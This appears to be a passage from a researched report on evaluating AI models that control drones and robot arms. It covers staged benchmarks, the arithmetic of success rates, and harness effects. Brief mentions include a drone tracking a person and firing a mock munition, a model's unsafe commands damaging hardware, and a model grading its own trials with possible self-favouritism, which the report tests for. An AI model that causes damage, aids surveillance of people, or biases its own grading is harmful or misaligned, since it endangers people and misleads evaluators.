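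The mission has five stages: building a map of the office from video, locating the drone on the map, flying between rooms, detecting the person, and following them. The models write a program for each stage. Andon Labs explained in a LessWrong discussion, *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, that when models had chosen every movement themselves, they performed very badly and the drone was far too slow to follow anyone.

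Andon Labs reproduced the stages in software so that it could run each one many times. Its staff, who are AI experts but not full-time roboticists, worked with coding agents to write a baseline program for each stage. They then joined the programs together and showed that the result could complete the mission. A model passes a stage if it scores at least as well as the baseline program, so a model that passes every stage could probably complete the mission too. Project Fetch had no such standard because neither of its teams finished.

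This kind of baseline will become out of date as coding agents improve. A team starting again in 2027 would probably write better programs, so Andon Labs needs to keep the 2026 versions so that scores stay comparable. A score of 100% also doesn't mean that a model flies as well as a skilled drone pilot.

Andon Labs tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Newer models got further on every stage, and Fable 5 did best. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's best run out of ten reached the baseline on four of the five stages and about 47% of the baseline score on the fifth, reconstruction, which involves building a map. Its average run reached the baseline on three stages, about six months after a model's best run first did so.

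Some of this lag comes from the scoring method. If a program has a 10% chance of reaching the baseline in each run, the chance that at least one run reaches it is 65% with ten runs and 88% with twenty. Making more attempts therefore tends to raise the best score and lengthen the apparent lag, even if the model hasn't changed. Reports of a best run should include the number of attempts. The six-month figure also comes from one benchmark in one office, so the lag may differ for other robots.

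Fable 5 then controlled a real drone through the whole mission. It detected and followed the person noticeably better than the baseline programs, but it couldn't get the drone from one room to another. Errors in its map made its position estimates and routes wrong, and at one point it flew the drone towards a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. In the office-loop test by Berman and colleagues, some models steering a robot dog had also misjudged where the robot was.

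Drone-Bench is better evidence of the direction of progress than of what a drone could do in a city. The drones flew slowly through one floor plan with few people, and nobody tested them outdoors or in crowds. Andon Labs ran all the evaluations and Anthropic did not have access to the benchmark, which reduces the risk that Anthropic tuned Fable 5 for the test.

### Results from later models

In July, Anthropic predicted that once a model could do the reconstruction stage, success on the whole mission would "suddenly be within reach". In September, Bloj (2026) reported in *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass Drone-Bench, beating an AI-assisted human on all five stages.

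世界新聞網's *危險無人機？*, a Chinese-language article that relays reporting by the San Francisco news site SFGATE, is slightly less favourable. It puts both Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 above 90% and describes them as almost as good as human-written code, whereas a model that beats the baseline on every stage would be better than that code. The accounts may differ because one uses best runs and the other uses averages. For now, it is safer to say that Astra can reach the baseline than that it does so reliably.

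The two accounts also imply different things about reconstruction. If the score above 90% is an average over five stages, reconstruction could still be at 47%, as long as the other four stages averaged just over 100% of the baseline. If Astra passed every stage, as Bloj reports, the best reconstruction score rose from about 47% to at least 100% in about two months. Better spatial reasoning may explain such a rise. Understanding Robots reports that OpenAI's launch videos for Astra included 3D models of a house and a car transmission. Making such models is a related skill, but the videos are weak evidence of how well Astra makes maps from drone footage.

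Another Andon Labs test, Blueprint-Bench 2, could have given some warning, because it requires a skill close to the one that held Fable 5 back. A model looks at about 20 photographs of each of 50 apartments and draws their floor plans. Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* page tracks the scores on a scale from 0 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect plan. When a mission is blocked by one skill, a tester can run a cheap test of that skill on every new model and save the full mission for models that improve.

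SFGATE also describes a video that opens with a prompt asking ChatGPT to find a man and follow him. A drone identifies him, follows him from room to room and fires a small mock munition. The video suggests that the whole mission now works on real hardware, but it shows only one run, which Andon Labs chose to publish. A repeat of the test by an independent group would be stronger evidence than another video. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says that the company makes no weapons and wants the public to know what AI can already do. Some critics question its motives.

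*DroneBench*, without the hyphen, is a different benchmark from Drone-Bench. It has four tasks in building a drone's control system, and recent models score above 50% on it. Those scores don't belong in the same series as Drone-Bench's.

Astra was also the first model to drive a real car through a course of cones, according to סרוגים's *נתנו למודלי AI שונים לנהוג ברכב אמיתי*, after GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Fable 5.1 had failed. It succeeded only on its second attempt. Its first ended about halfway, roughly where Fable 5.1's best attempt had ended, so stopping after one try would have hidden the difference between the two models.

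### The arithmetic of chained stages

If every stage of a mission must succeed, and success at one stage doesn't affect the next, the chance of completing the mission is the product of the chances of success at each stage, as in the plate example. A model with a 90% chance of success at each of five stages would complete about 59% of missions (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). To complete 95%, it would need about a 99% chance at each stage (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95).

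| Success at each of five stages | Success on the whole mission |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

Steady progress at every stage therefore raises the mission score slowly at first and then quickly. Raising the success rate at each stage from 50% to 70% adds 14 points to the mission score, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds 42. Someone who tracked only completed missions would see little change over several releases and might conclude that the models had stalled.

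The jump is sharper when one stage lags behind the others. If four stages succeed 95% of the time and the fifth never does, the mission always fails. If a new release raises the fifth stage to 90%, the mission succeeds 73% of the time. Anthropic expected this pattern after testing Fable 5. It is the main reason for measuring stages separately, because the jump is much less surprising to someone who already knows that the other four stages are good enough.

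The Drone-Bench percentages don't work in this formula because they are shares of the baseline's score, not chances of success. A map with a reconstruction score of 47%, for example, might make the mission fail every time.

Multiplying the stage success rates also assumes that the stages don't affect one another, which is rarely true. If five stages each succeed 90% of the time, the mission's success rate could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is 90% when the same difficult rooms cause the failures at every stage, so that they all fall in the same runs, and 50% when every failure falls in a different run. Multiplying gives a reasonable first estimate, but a tester still needs to run complete missions to find the true rate.

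If a robot could detect each failure, undo it and retry once with the same chance of success, the success rate of a 90% stage would rise to 99% (1 − 0.1²), and the mission would succeed 95% of the time instead of 59%. Noticing a failure is therefore almost as valuable as avoiding one, provided the failure can still be undone.

It takes many runs to tell a stage that a model completes 90% of the time from one it completes 99% of the time. At a 90% success rate, the model has about a 35% chance of passing ten runs out of ten. A model with a perfect score over ten runs may therefore complete only 59% of missions with five such stages.

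### When stage scores mislead

A stage score can be too high because the stage test gives the model better information than it would have during a mission. Fable 5's best runs reached the baseline for locating the drone and for flying between rooms, but it failed at both on the real drone because its own map was wrong. A tester can check for this by running each later stage twice, once with correct information from the stage before and once with the model's own output from that stage. The difference between the two scores shows how much the model's earlier errors lower its later score.

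Scores can also be too low. In *Butter-Bench*, Grok 4 scored zero on three of the five stages, so multiplying its stage scores predicts no successful deliveries, but it made two in five attempts. One reason may be that the whole delivery had no four-metre limit, so the model didn't need the route planning it had failed at. The small sample may be another, since a model with a 20% success rate would score zero in five runs about a third of the time.

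A reader in the LessWrong discussion raised a similar doubt about Drone-Bench. The reader pointed out that a person looking for someone in an office would start walking and build up a picture on the way, rather than map the whole floor first. Andon Labs answered that letting models choose each movement is too slow. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a program could also start searching before it had a complete map. A model that found such a method could complete the mission while still failing the reconstruction stage, so the whole mission is worth trying occasionally, even with a model that fails one of its stages.

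The list of stages may also leave out the hardest part. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) tested nine models at steering simulated drones. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, reached the target area in 90% of its approach flights but completed only 35%, often because it declared its arrival too early or not at all. Some small models reached the target more reliably than frontier models, so a test that scored only reaching the target would have ranked them higher. People who design tests for robot arms must similarly decide how much credit to give when the arm touches an object but never picks it up.

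Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60% at planning a route in short stages, the best of any model in *Butter-Bench*, but its success was partly luck. Sharrock and colleagues found from its records that it kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, regardless of the walls. After enough failed attempts, the robot had drifted around the corner and was within four metres of its destination. When the same model had to pick out the bag of butter, it identified the correct bag as a likely match, but got lost while trying to take a closer look and gave up without answering. The test scored this the same as a confident wrong answer, although giving up would usually be better in a real home.

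High stage scores in one office also don't imply success on missions elsewhere. *MissionBench* gives a model a single instruction and scores it on the complete mission. It has 120 inspection, manipulation and patrol missions in five simulated environments, and the best of its 22 models succeeded less than 35% of the time. These results are not directly comparable with Drone-Bench's, because the MissionBench models had to decide each move during the flight, whereas the Drone-Bench models wrote programs. They do suggest repeating Drone-Bench's five stages in a second office, now that Astra has reportedly passed them in the first. This would show whether Astra can handle an unfamiliar building. Fable 5 should repeat the stages there too, so that the new series starts with more than one model.

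## Testing direct control of real robot arms

In a simulator, a robot arm usually stops where the model sends it. A real arm sags under its own weight, so the gripper ends up a little below its target. Cameras cause errors too. In an overhead camera's image, the top of a tall bottle appears to one side of its base, an effect called parallax, so a model that estimates the bottle's position from its cap may reach for the wrong place. Software can correct for this if the camera's position relative to the arm is known exactly. This measurement, called the calibration, becomes less accurate as mounts shift and parts wear.

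A program that works every time in simulation can fail on a real robot, because an error of a few millimetres can ruin a grasp on a thin edge, though it rarely matters when dropping a block into a bowl. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a failure with ASPIRE, a system in which a language model writes a robot program, debugs it, and then leaves it unchanged. In a simulator that reproduced the real table and blocks at the correct sizes, ASPIRE's program for building a six-block pyramid passed all 25 trials. After more debugging on the real robot, the finished program built the pyramid in only 1 of 10 attempts. GPT-6 Astra built it in 10 of 10 when it stayed in control throughout and could react to what the cameras showed.

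Hardware problems can also cut tests on real robots short. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* reports that one team stopped testing GPT-6 Astra on real arms after 33 recorded trials because the model's unsafe commands had damaged the hardware. In Robocurve's own trials, Gemini 4 Argon sometimes took so long to choose a command that an arm overheated while holding a strained position, which ended the trial. This problem would not appear in a simulator that pauses while the model chooses a command.

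Simulated scores can also be too low. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, a 2026 Apple study by Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, ran Claude Opus 5.5 on 120 simulated arm tasks and examined 206 failed trials. It traced 135 of these to the test itself. In those trials, either an ordinary gripper couldn't hold the object or the scoring code rejected a correct result.

### One trial, step by step

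Robocurve published its hardware study in October 2026 with academics from two Californian universities. They believe it is the first systematic comparison of many frontier models on a shared set of physical tasks. Their robot is a pair of YAM arms, made by I2RT, with a camera on each wrist and a third pointed down at the table. In one task, "store in safe", the robot has to put three objects into a safe and close the lid.

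At the start of a trial, the software sends the model the instruction, an explanation of how to operate the robot, the camera images, and the current positions of the arms and grippers. The model can respond by moving the arms, declaring the task done, or giving up. If it gives up, it has to explain why, so it can use this option to refuse an unsafe task or report that a mistake has made the task impossible.

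The model moves each arm by giving it seven numbers, as in the plate example. The last number sets the gripper, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). Two safeguards check the resulting joint angles before the arms move. One cuts back any command that exceeds the arm's limits, and the other restricts how far an arm can travel in a single action, to prevent sudden movements that could injure someone or damage equipment. A long reach may therefore take more than one action.

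After each movement, the software adds the new images and readings to the model's record of the trial, and the model chooses its next action. This continues until the model ends the trial, the hardware develops a fault, or the model has taken 40 actions. The model can't write programs, so it has to estimate every position from the images.

### Scoring partial progress

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* covers four models from OpenAI, three from Google and two from Anthropic. The researchers ran some of the nine at several levels of reasoning effort or service speed, which made fifteen configurations. They ran each configuration 20 times on each of six tasks, for 1,800 trials in all. The tasks were storing objects in the safe, stacking bowls, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing bottles upright.

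The sub-task score for the safe rises in four steps. One object in the safe earns 25%, two earn 50%, three earn 75%, and three with the lid closed earn 100%. A model that puts two objects inside and then bumps the lid shut therefore scores 50%. Each trial is scored at the highest step reached, so a model that puts in all three objects and then knocks one out still scores 75%.

The strongest models averaged 45% to 48% over the six tasks. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 48.4%, effectively tied with Opus 5.5 at extra-high reasoning effort, which was 0.13 points behind. Trials earned partial credit, and the strongest models made consistent partial progress but finished relatively few trials. The doubling time of 53.9 days that the researchers calculated from these averages therefore mostly reflects growth in partial progress.

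Stacking bowls was easier to finish. Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each stacked the bowls in at least 70% of their trials. The other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash) each did so in at most 25%.

Almost no model could stand up a bottle. With each model in its best configuration, 6 of 180 trials ended with one bottle standing, and none ended with two. Much of the difficulty came from the set-up. The bottles were so far from the robot's base that the arms had to stretch almost straight to reach them, which left few ways to grip a bottle and turn it upright. The software also stopped the gripper from pitching up or down by more than about 34 degrees. The result is weak evidence that frontier models can't stand up bottles, and a tester who moved the bottles closer might see a sudden improvement with the same models.

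The bottle task also limits the average. A model that completed the other five tasks every time but scored zero on this one would average 83%.

### What the stronger models did better

The models rarely got stuck on what to do next. They usually kept making progress until they finished, ran out of actions, or made a mistake they couldn't undo. The scores therefore depend heavily on how much a model can do with 40 actions, and weaker models wasted many of theirs on failed grasps. The table gives the share of grasp attempts in which the gripper closed on nothing, for the seven models with published figures.

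| Model | Failed grasps | Trials with the bowls stacked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | At most 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 59% | At most 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | At most 25% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46% | At least 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32–39% | At least 70% |

Opus 5 failed to grasp objects no more often than the strongest models, so a tester who recorded only the failure rate would have ranked it among the best. But it needed an average of 6.7 actions to get the gripper into position. At that rate, about six grasps would use up 40 actions. It also tended to overestimate the width of objects. In 19% of its attempts, it left the gripper at least a tenth open, which was often too wide to hold anything.

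The bowls were too wide for the gripper, so the only way to lift one was to pinch its side. Every model found this approach, but the sides were so thin that the gripper's reading looked the same whether it had pinched the bowl or closed on nothing. The stronger models checked their grasp by lifting the gripper to see whether the bowl came with it. The weaker models often treated the reading as a miss and used more actions to regrasp a bowl they were already holding.

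Sag and parallax caused errors for all the models, but the stronger ones were better at detecting these errors and compensating for them. Bagherieh and colleagues describe how Opus 5.5 did this on their own robot. When a movement missed, the model compared the gripper's position in the images with the position it had commanded. It attributed the difference to the calibration, worked out a correction, and used that for the rest of the trial.

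When one of the stronger models scored low, it had usually made a mistake that extra actions couldn't undo. Some models knocked an object off the table or bumped the safe shut too early. Opus 5.5 once squeezed the curved side of a pen lid and shot it out of reach.

### Higher scores with code and two hours

Jia and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra on YAM arms, but its success rates were much higher. Counting only complete successes, it succeeded in at least 80% of attempts at seven of eight tasks. The times and costs in the table are averages over successful attempts only.

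| Task | Successes | Time | Cost of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble four pairs of parts | 8 of 10 | 37 min | $16.62 |
| Build a pyramid of blocks | 10 of 10 | 22 min | $11.69 |
| Build two towers | 10 of 10 | 21 min | $9.92 |
| Build a six-block tower | 9 of 10 | 28 min | $14.93 |
| Turn six dice to a given number | 10 of 10 | 38 min | $21.07 |
| Throw an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11 min | $8.24 |
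| Fold a towel, one end after the other | 5 of 5 | 51 min | $24.14 |
| Fold a towel, both ends together | 3 of 5 | 21 min | $7.46 |

Easier tasks don't explain the difference. Jia and colleagues chose these tasks because they found that moving objects into bowls was easy. In the assembly task, the tightest pair of parts had less than a millimetre of clearance on each side. Earlier, with direct control, the same model had fitted a puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20 attempts.

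Time is one likely explanation. Jia and colleagues allowed two hours per trial and did not impose a 40-action limit, so Astra could miss a grasp, take another picture and try again. In one assembly run, a tube fell over each time the robot let go. Astra started picking it up at a 15-degree tilt so it could set the tube down straight, then moved the gripper away to check that the tube stayed standing.

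Astra could also write and run code during the trial. Jia and colleagues supplied depth readings, calibration data and, for some tasks, a video of a person doing the job, while the Robocurve models got camera images and the positions of the arms. In another run, Astra wrote a program that used the wrist camera's depth readings to find the flat surface of a pin it was holding, and from that worked out where the tip was. In the Robocurve trials, it would have had to judge the tip's position by eye.

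These conditions all changed at once, so the two studies can't show how much each contributed. Simulated tests by Bagherieh and colleagues offer some evidence that depth readings weren't the main cause, at least for Opus 5.5, which succeeded in 82.8% of trials with all its information and 81.1% without depth readings. Being able to run code may matter more. On 30 of the same tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 84.7% of trials with the Bagherieh team's software and 25.3% with another group's software, which didn't let the model run code and had it move in small steps.

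Their real-world results support the same conclusion. Opus 5.5 at high reasoning effort completed 104 of 108 trials over twelve tasks, such as nesting cups and pushing cubes into a row with a spatula. It averaged 38.2% in the Robocurve test at the same effort.

| | *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* | Jia and colleagues | Bagherieh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Two YAM arms | One or two YAM arms | One Franka arm |
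| Limit for each trial | 40 actions | 120 minutes | 5 minutes of execution, not counting the model's reasoning |
| Code during the trial | No | Yes | Yes |
| Credit for partial progress | Yes | No | No |
| Best result with real arms | 48.4% average score | 80% or more on seven of eight tasks | 96.3% of trials |

Part of that 96.3% comes from letting Opus 5.5 continue after a fault. A Franka arm stops when it detects a collision, and Opus 5.5 could clear the fault and carry on. When a fault ended the trial, as a hardware fault does in Robocurve's test, its successes fell from 104 to 94. The two pretrained policies in the same study, whose trials also ended at a fault, completed 49 and 30. Opus 5.5's 94 is the fairer figure to compare with these, and it is still far ahead.

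A generous limit can hide differences in success rate between models. Jia and colleagues gave several models a shorter assembly task with two pairs of parts. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 5 of 5 attempts, even though Sol and Opus 5 were among the weaker models in Robocurve's test. Their times differed, averaging 9 minutes for Astra, 14 for Sol and 22 for Opus 5. Five attempts are also too few to show how reliable a model is. On the pyramid, Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and Astra in all 10.

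A tight limit on actions shows which release works more efficiently, while a loose one shows which tasks are possible at all. A model can improve a lot on one measure and hardly at all on the other. Running each trial under the loose limit and recording the score after 40 actions would be useful, although a model that knows it has only 40 actions might behave differently.

Software changes can also shorten task times. Jia and colleagues built a second version in which Astra could send a short series of measurements and movements at once, and the software stopped the series if a step went wrong. Average times fell by more than half on all five tasks they tried, and the time for the four-pair assembly fell from 37 minutes to under 8. The model was the same, so the speedup does not reflect progress from one release to the next.

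### Judging one action at a time

A score for a whole trial doesn't show which movements failed or whether the model corrected them. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined single actions taken by GPT-6 Astra on twelve sets of tasks. Astra stated the purpose of each command, such as "close around the purple block", and a second instance of Astra used images from before and after to judge whether the action had worked. The judging model needed the stated purpose because the same movement might be a failed grasp or a deliberate step towards a grasp. Without that purpose, it agreed with people on only 25% of actions, down from 79%.

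Of the successful trials, 49.8% contained at least one failed action, so Astra often succeeded by correcting itself. In one trial, it closed the gripper in front of a block, opened it again, moved back and caught the block on the second try. Over all twelve sets, Astra eventually recovered from 57.7% of failed actions. The success rate was 75% for trials with no failed action, 40% for those with one or two, and 13% for those with three or more. Hard tasks cause both more failed actions and more failed trials, so these rates don't measure how much one mistake lowers the chance of success.

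Grasping was the most common problem here too, accounting for 54% of failed actions. Three in five failed grasps went wrong as the gripper closed, often because it was slightly too high or too far to one side. In nearly one in ten, Astra had lost the object but kept lifting or carrying with an empty gripper. The lift check that helped with Robocurve's bowls would catch some of these errors if the model looked at the images afterwards.

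How often Astra recovered depended on the kind of failure.

| What went wrong | Failures it recovered from |
|---|---|
| The arm or gripper didn't complete its movement | 68% |
| It failed to grasp the object or lost it | 64% |
| It bumped into something or moved it by accident | 59% |
| It held the object but missed the exact target | 36% |
| A tool made contact but had no effect | 30% |

These figures qualify Robocurve's claim that a larger action budget would almost certainly help every model finish more tasks. More attempts seem to help with grasping, but for missed targets and ineffective tools, the recovery rate rose by less than three percentage points after the first 30 further actions. Fitting parts together may therefore require better measurements rather than more attempts, which would be consistent with Astra's success at assembly when it could write code.

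Most of this evidence comes from simulation, with 9,923 of the 12,163 failed actions coming from a single simulated benchmark, RoboDojo. On StationeryBench, a set of real desk tasks for two arms, Astra completed 7 of 100 trials and recovered from 32% of its failures, compared with 57% on RoboDojo. Astra had fewer chances to recover on StationeryBench, because the trials there averaged about 15 actions, compared with about 50 on RoboDojo. If we count only recoveries within ten actions, the gap shrinks to 31% against 41%. The tasks also differed, so even the smaller gap may not come from the use of real hardware.

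Du and colleagues also report that choosing the wrong object accounted for only 0.2% of Astra's failures. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because they counted an action as a wrong choice only if it contradicted the purpose Astra had just stated. For example, if the task required key 3 but Astra said it would press key 7 and then did so, the action counted as a success.

### How far to trust Robocurve's scores

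GPT-6 Astra graded every trial in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* from the camera footage, including its own, so it might have favoured itself. Du and colleagues tested for a similar bias with 400 of Astra's actions that people had also judged. People marked 264 of them as failures, and Astra accepted 19 of those (7%) as successes. Other leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic accepted 27% to 31% of the same failures.

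That is some evidence against favouritism, but Astra was strict in general. The published accuracy figures imply that it also failed to recognise 64 of the 136 actions that people had marked as successful. When those people rechecked the disagreements, they mostly agreed with Astra, although they were reviewing its answer rather than judging afresh.

If Astra was equally strict with Robocurve's footage, every model's score is too low, but the ranking may be about right. The check can't show whether Astra grades other companies' models more strictly than itself, because all 400 actions were its own. Seeing whether an object is in a safe is also easier than judging a half-finished movement, so grading errors may be less common in Robocurve's test. Robocurve could settle much of this by having people grade a random sample of trials without knowing which model was in control.

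Letting a trial keep its highest score is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do at some point in a trial. It is less useful for judging whether anyone would want the robot, since a person who asked for three objects in a safe would not be satisfied to find only two at the end. Jia and colleagues were stricter in the assembly task, where all four pairs had to stay together. Graders could record both the highest and final scores from the same footage.

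Opus 5 ran only at medium reasoning effort, while Opus 5.5 ran at medium, high and extra-high, so the fairer comparison is between their medium runs. Opus 5.5's score rose from 38.2% at high effort to 48.3% at extra-high, so using its best result would credit the new release with gains that came from extra reasoning. GPT-6 Astra had four configurations, which gave it more chances of a lucky high score than models with only one.

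Twenty trials of a task is a lot for tests on real hardware, but a 50% success rate over that many trials is still uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way. The gap between 25% and 70% on the bowls is probably real, but a ten-point difference between two models on one task could easily be chance.

All the trials used one type of robot in one test programme, and the bottle task shows how much the score can depend on choices such as where to put the objects. Bagherieh and colleagues reduced this problem by spreading their trials over three copies of their set-up, which differed in calibration, cabling and wear. Robocurve, a start-up, also has a commercial interest in robot testing, because it hopes to create the measure everyone relies on. That gives it reason to be accurate, but also to want its results noticed.

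The Apple study supports the claim that frontier models can control real arms, but it doesn't replicate Robocurve's scores because it used a different arm, different tasks and a different interface. Another laboratory could replicate them, since I2RT sells the arms and Robocurve has open-sourced its control software. That laboratory should begin with one of the nine models Robocurve tested, to find out how much the score changes with the robot and the room. It could then add a newer model such as Claude Fable 5.2, which Du and colleagues used only to judge another model's actions.

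## Separating the model's progress from that of the software around it

Three harnesses built around GPT-6 Astra have scored 57.1%, 74.8% and 83.3% on RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Bagherieh and colleagues list the two lower scores, and Wu and colleagues report the highest for their own harness. A company that tested an old model in the lowest-scoring harness and a new model in the highest-scoring one could announce a gain of 26 points even if the new model were no better.

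### Running both models in both harnesses

Evaluators can separate the model's progress from the harness's by running the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses, on the same tasks and from the same starting positions. This table uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic.

| Invented success rates | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 35% |
| New model | 40% | 70% |

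The announced gain would be 50 points, from 20% to 70%. In the old harness, the new model scores 20 points higher than the old one. The new harness adds 15 points to the old model's score. The remaining 15 points (70 − 40 − 35 + 20), called the interaction, appear only when the new model and the new harness are combined. The interaction could arise if the new harness lets a model run code during a trial and only the new model codes well enough to benefit.

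The interaction can't be attributed to either the model or the harness alone, so it is best to report the model's gain as a range, from 20 points in the old harness to 35 in the new one. The size of the interaction also depends on whether gains are measured as differences or ratios. In this example the new model doubles the success rate in both harnesses, so a comparison of ratios would show no interaction.

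Splitting a gain between the model and the harness takes many trials. With 100 trials for each of the four combinations, the model's 20-point gain in the old harness has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and the interaction has one of about 18. Four times as many trials would halve both margins of error.

Real interactions can be large and negative. The table below gives RoboLab scores from AMP1, the harness that Bagherieh and colleagues built. Claude Haiku 5.5 is smaller than Opus 5.5 rather than older, but the same arithmetic applies.

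| Measured success rates | Camera images only | Also depth, calibration and software that locates objects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.7% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.8% | 82.8% |

The extra information raised Haiku 5.5's score by 41 points and that of Opus 5.5, which could work out much of it by comparing views from different positions, by only 7. The harness that supplied this information therefore cut the measured gap between the two models by about half.

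With the AMP1 harness held fixed, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 35.2% of trials and Opus 5.5 in 82.8%, which is good evidence of progress between those models. But the difference between AMP1 and the small-step harness described earlier was even larger, at 59 points for Opus 5.5. Bagherieh and colleagues conclude that the model matters far more than any change to the harness, which holds for the variations they tried within AMP1 but not for harnesses in general.

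### What ready-made functions contribute to code control

In code control, much of a score can come from functions that people wrote beforehand. If the harness has a function that stacks a list of objects in order, the model can finish a stacking task with one line of code. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such functions help. Twelve models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote programs for seven simulated tasks, such as lifting a cube and passing an object from one arm to the other. Each model had 100 trials per task at each of these levels of help.

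| Functions the program could call | How it located objects | Examples of how to use the functions |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made actions, such as grasping a named object | Exact positions from the simulator | None |
| Ready-made actions | Camera and depth images | None |
| Basic steps, such as finding an object in an image or calculating joint angles | Camera and depth images | Included |
| Basic steps | Camera and depth images | None |

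Average success fell from each row to the next. A model might have to combine dozens of lines of code correctly to replace one ready-made action, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*. Programs crashed more often at the lower levels, but this explained only part of the fall.

With basic steps and no examples, even the best model averaged a little over 30%, while programs written by people averaged 88.5%. The gap overstates how much better people are at writing these programs. Seven of the paper's authors wrote the human programs and could test and debug them until they worked, whereas each model had to write its program in one attempt.

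Most models improved when they could see error messages and revise their code. Gemini 3 Pro did better with basic steps and several rounds of feedback than with ready-made actions and a single round. Fu and colleagues recommend judging models mainly on the basic steps, because ready-made actions hide weaknesses and limit what a program can do.

Newer results support that advice. Bagherieh and colleagues gave thirteen models optional routines for grasping and placing. The six weakest models improved, by up to 17.6 points, while the four strongest got worse, by up to 7.5. The grasping routine retried automatically after a miss and reported only whether it eventually succeeded, so a strong model couldn't see what had gone wrong and correct it. A harness with such routines makes successive releases look more alike than they are.

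### What CaP-Agent0 recovers

Fu and colleagues also built a harness, CaP-Agent0, that makes up for the missing functions without further training. After each program runs, a second model describes in words what has changed in the scene. The harness also supplies nine general-purpose functions taken from earlier successful programs. At each turn, it requests nine candidate programs and uses another model call to merge them into one.

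Using only basic steps, CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. The agent could look at the result and try again, while the human-written programs ran once, so this doesn't show that it writes better code than an expert. The result also can't be credited to one model, because the nine functions came from all twelve models' successes on these same seven tasks, and in one version the candidate programs came from three companies' models.

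Two tasks in a simulated home are better evidence, because the nine functions did not come from them. CaP-Agent0 picked up a radio in 56% of 25 trials, compared with 36% for a program written by a human, and both picked up a soda can in 72%. CaP-Agent0 did better with the radio mainly because it moved the robot when it couldn't see the radio properly.

Advice about harnesses can go out of date or depend on the rest of the harness. In *CaP-X*, Fu and colleagues found that models wrote better code from written descriptions than from raw images, but in AMP1, replacing images with descriptions cut Opus 5.5's success rate from 75.8% to 36.8%. Newer models don't fully explain the difference, because Opus 4.5, tested in both studies, almost always failed in AMP1 with only text. A more likely reason is that the programs in *CaP-X* could still call software to find objects in the images, while the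 text-only version of AMP1 had no such help.

### Agents that write, keep and revise their own tools

In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (September 2026), Ge, Zhou and colleagues had a model write the ready-made functions. A programming agent, usually Claude Fable 5.1, wrote and tested them, and revised them after failures, with some guidance from a person. One function, for example, approached an object, grasped it, carried it and put it down. The researchers then froze the functions and gave them to a second model, the execution agent, which looked at the scene, chose a function, saw the result and chose again.

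They tested four execution agents on five tasks from RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. Each figure in the table covers 25 trials.

| Execution agent | Direct control | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 60% |

Success across all four agents rose from 18% to 53%. Much of the increase came from the block-swapping task, where agents succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with the tools and none of 20 without them. The tools for that task included a procedure for placing a block on a pad. Excluding that task, success rose from 22.5% to 42.5%.

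With the same tools, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 succeeded in 12 of 50 trials when they had to write a complete program in advance, and in 28 of 50 when they chose the next tool after seeing each result. A person choosing the tools through a graphical interface succeeded in 23 of 25, so most of the remaining failures probably came from the models' choices rather than from the tools.

For the clothes-folding task, the programming agent revised an ordinary pick-and-place tool seven times until it could pinch and carry cloth. With the final version, a person folded the garment in 4 of 5 trials, and the four models folded it in 5 of 40. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 usually failed because they pinched the very tip of a sleeve, where the fingers closed on nothing.

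This method makes it hard to separate the model from the harness, since GPT-6 Astra's 52% depends on tools that Claude wrote. A workable rule is to credit the tested model with whatever it writes during the trial, and to count anything prepared earlier as part of the harness, whoever wrote it. Evaluators should also report how long that preparation took. Ge and colleagues didn't measure this, so the tools may have saved less time overall than the trials suggest.

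Stored experience raises the same problem. Bagherieh and colleagues added a folder to AMP1 in which Opus 5.5 could save notes and code while practising RoboDojo tasks. After up to 48 practice trials per task, its success rate on new layouts rose from 26.4% to 84.1%, although the model itself hadn't changed. The 84.1% somewhat overstates typical performance because the researchers repeated the practice five times per task and evaluated the most successful version. Haiku 5.5 reached 19.8% with its own notes and 42.7% with notes by Opus 5.5, so anyone reporting such a score needs to state which model wrote the notes.

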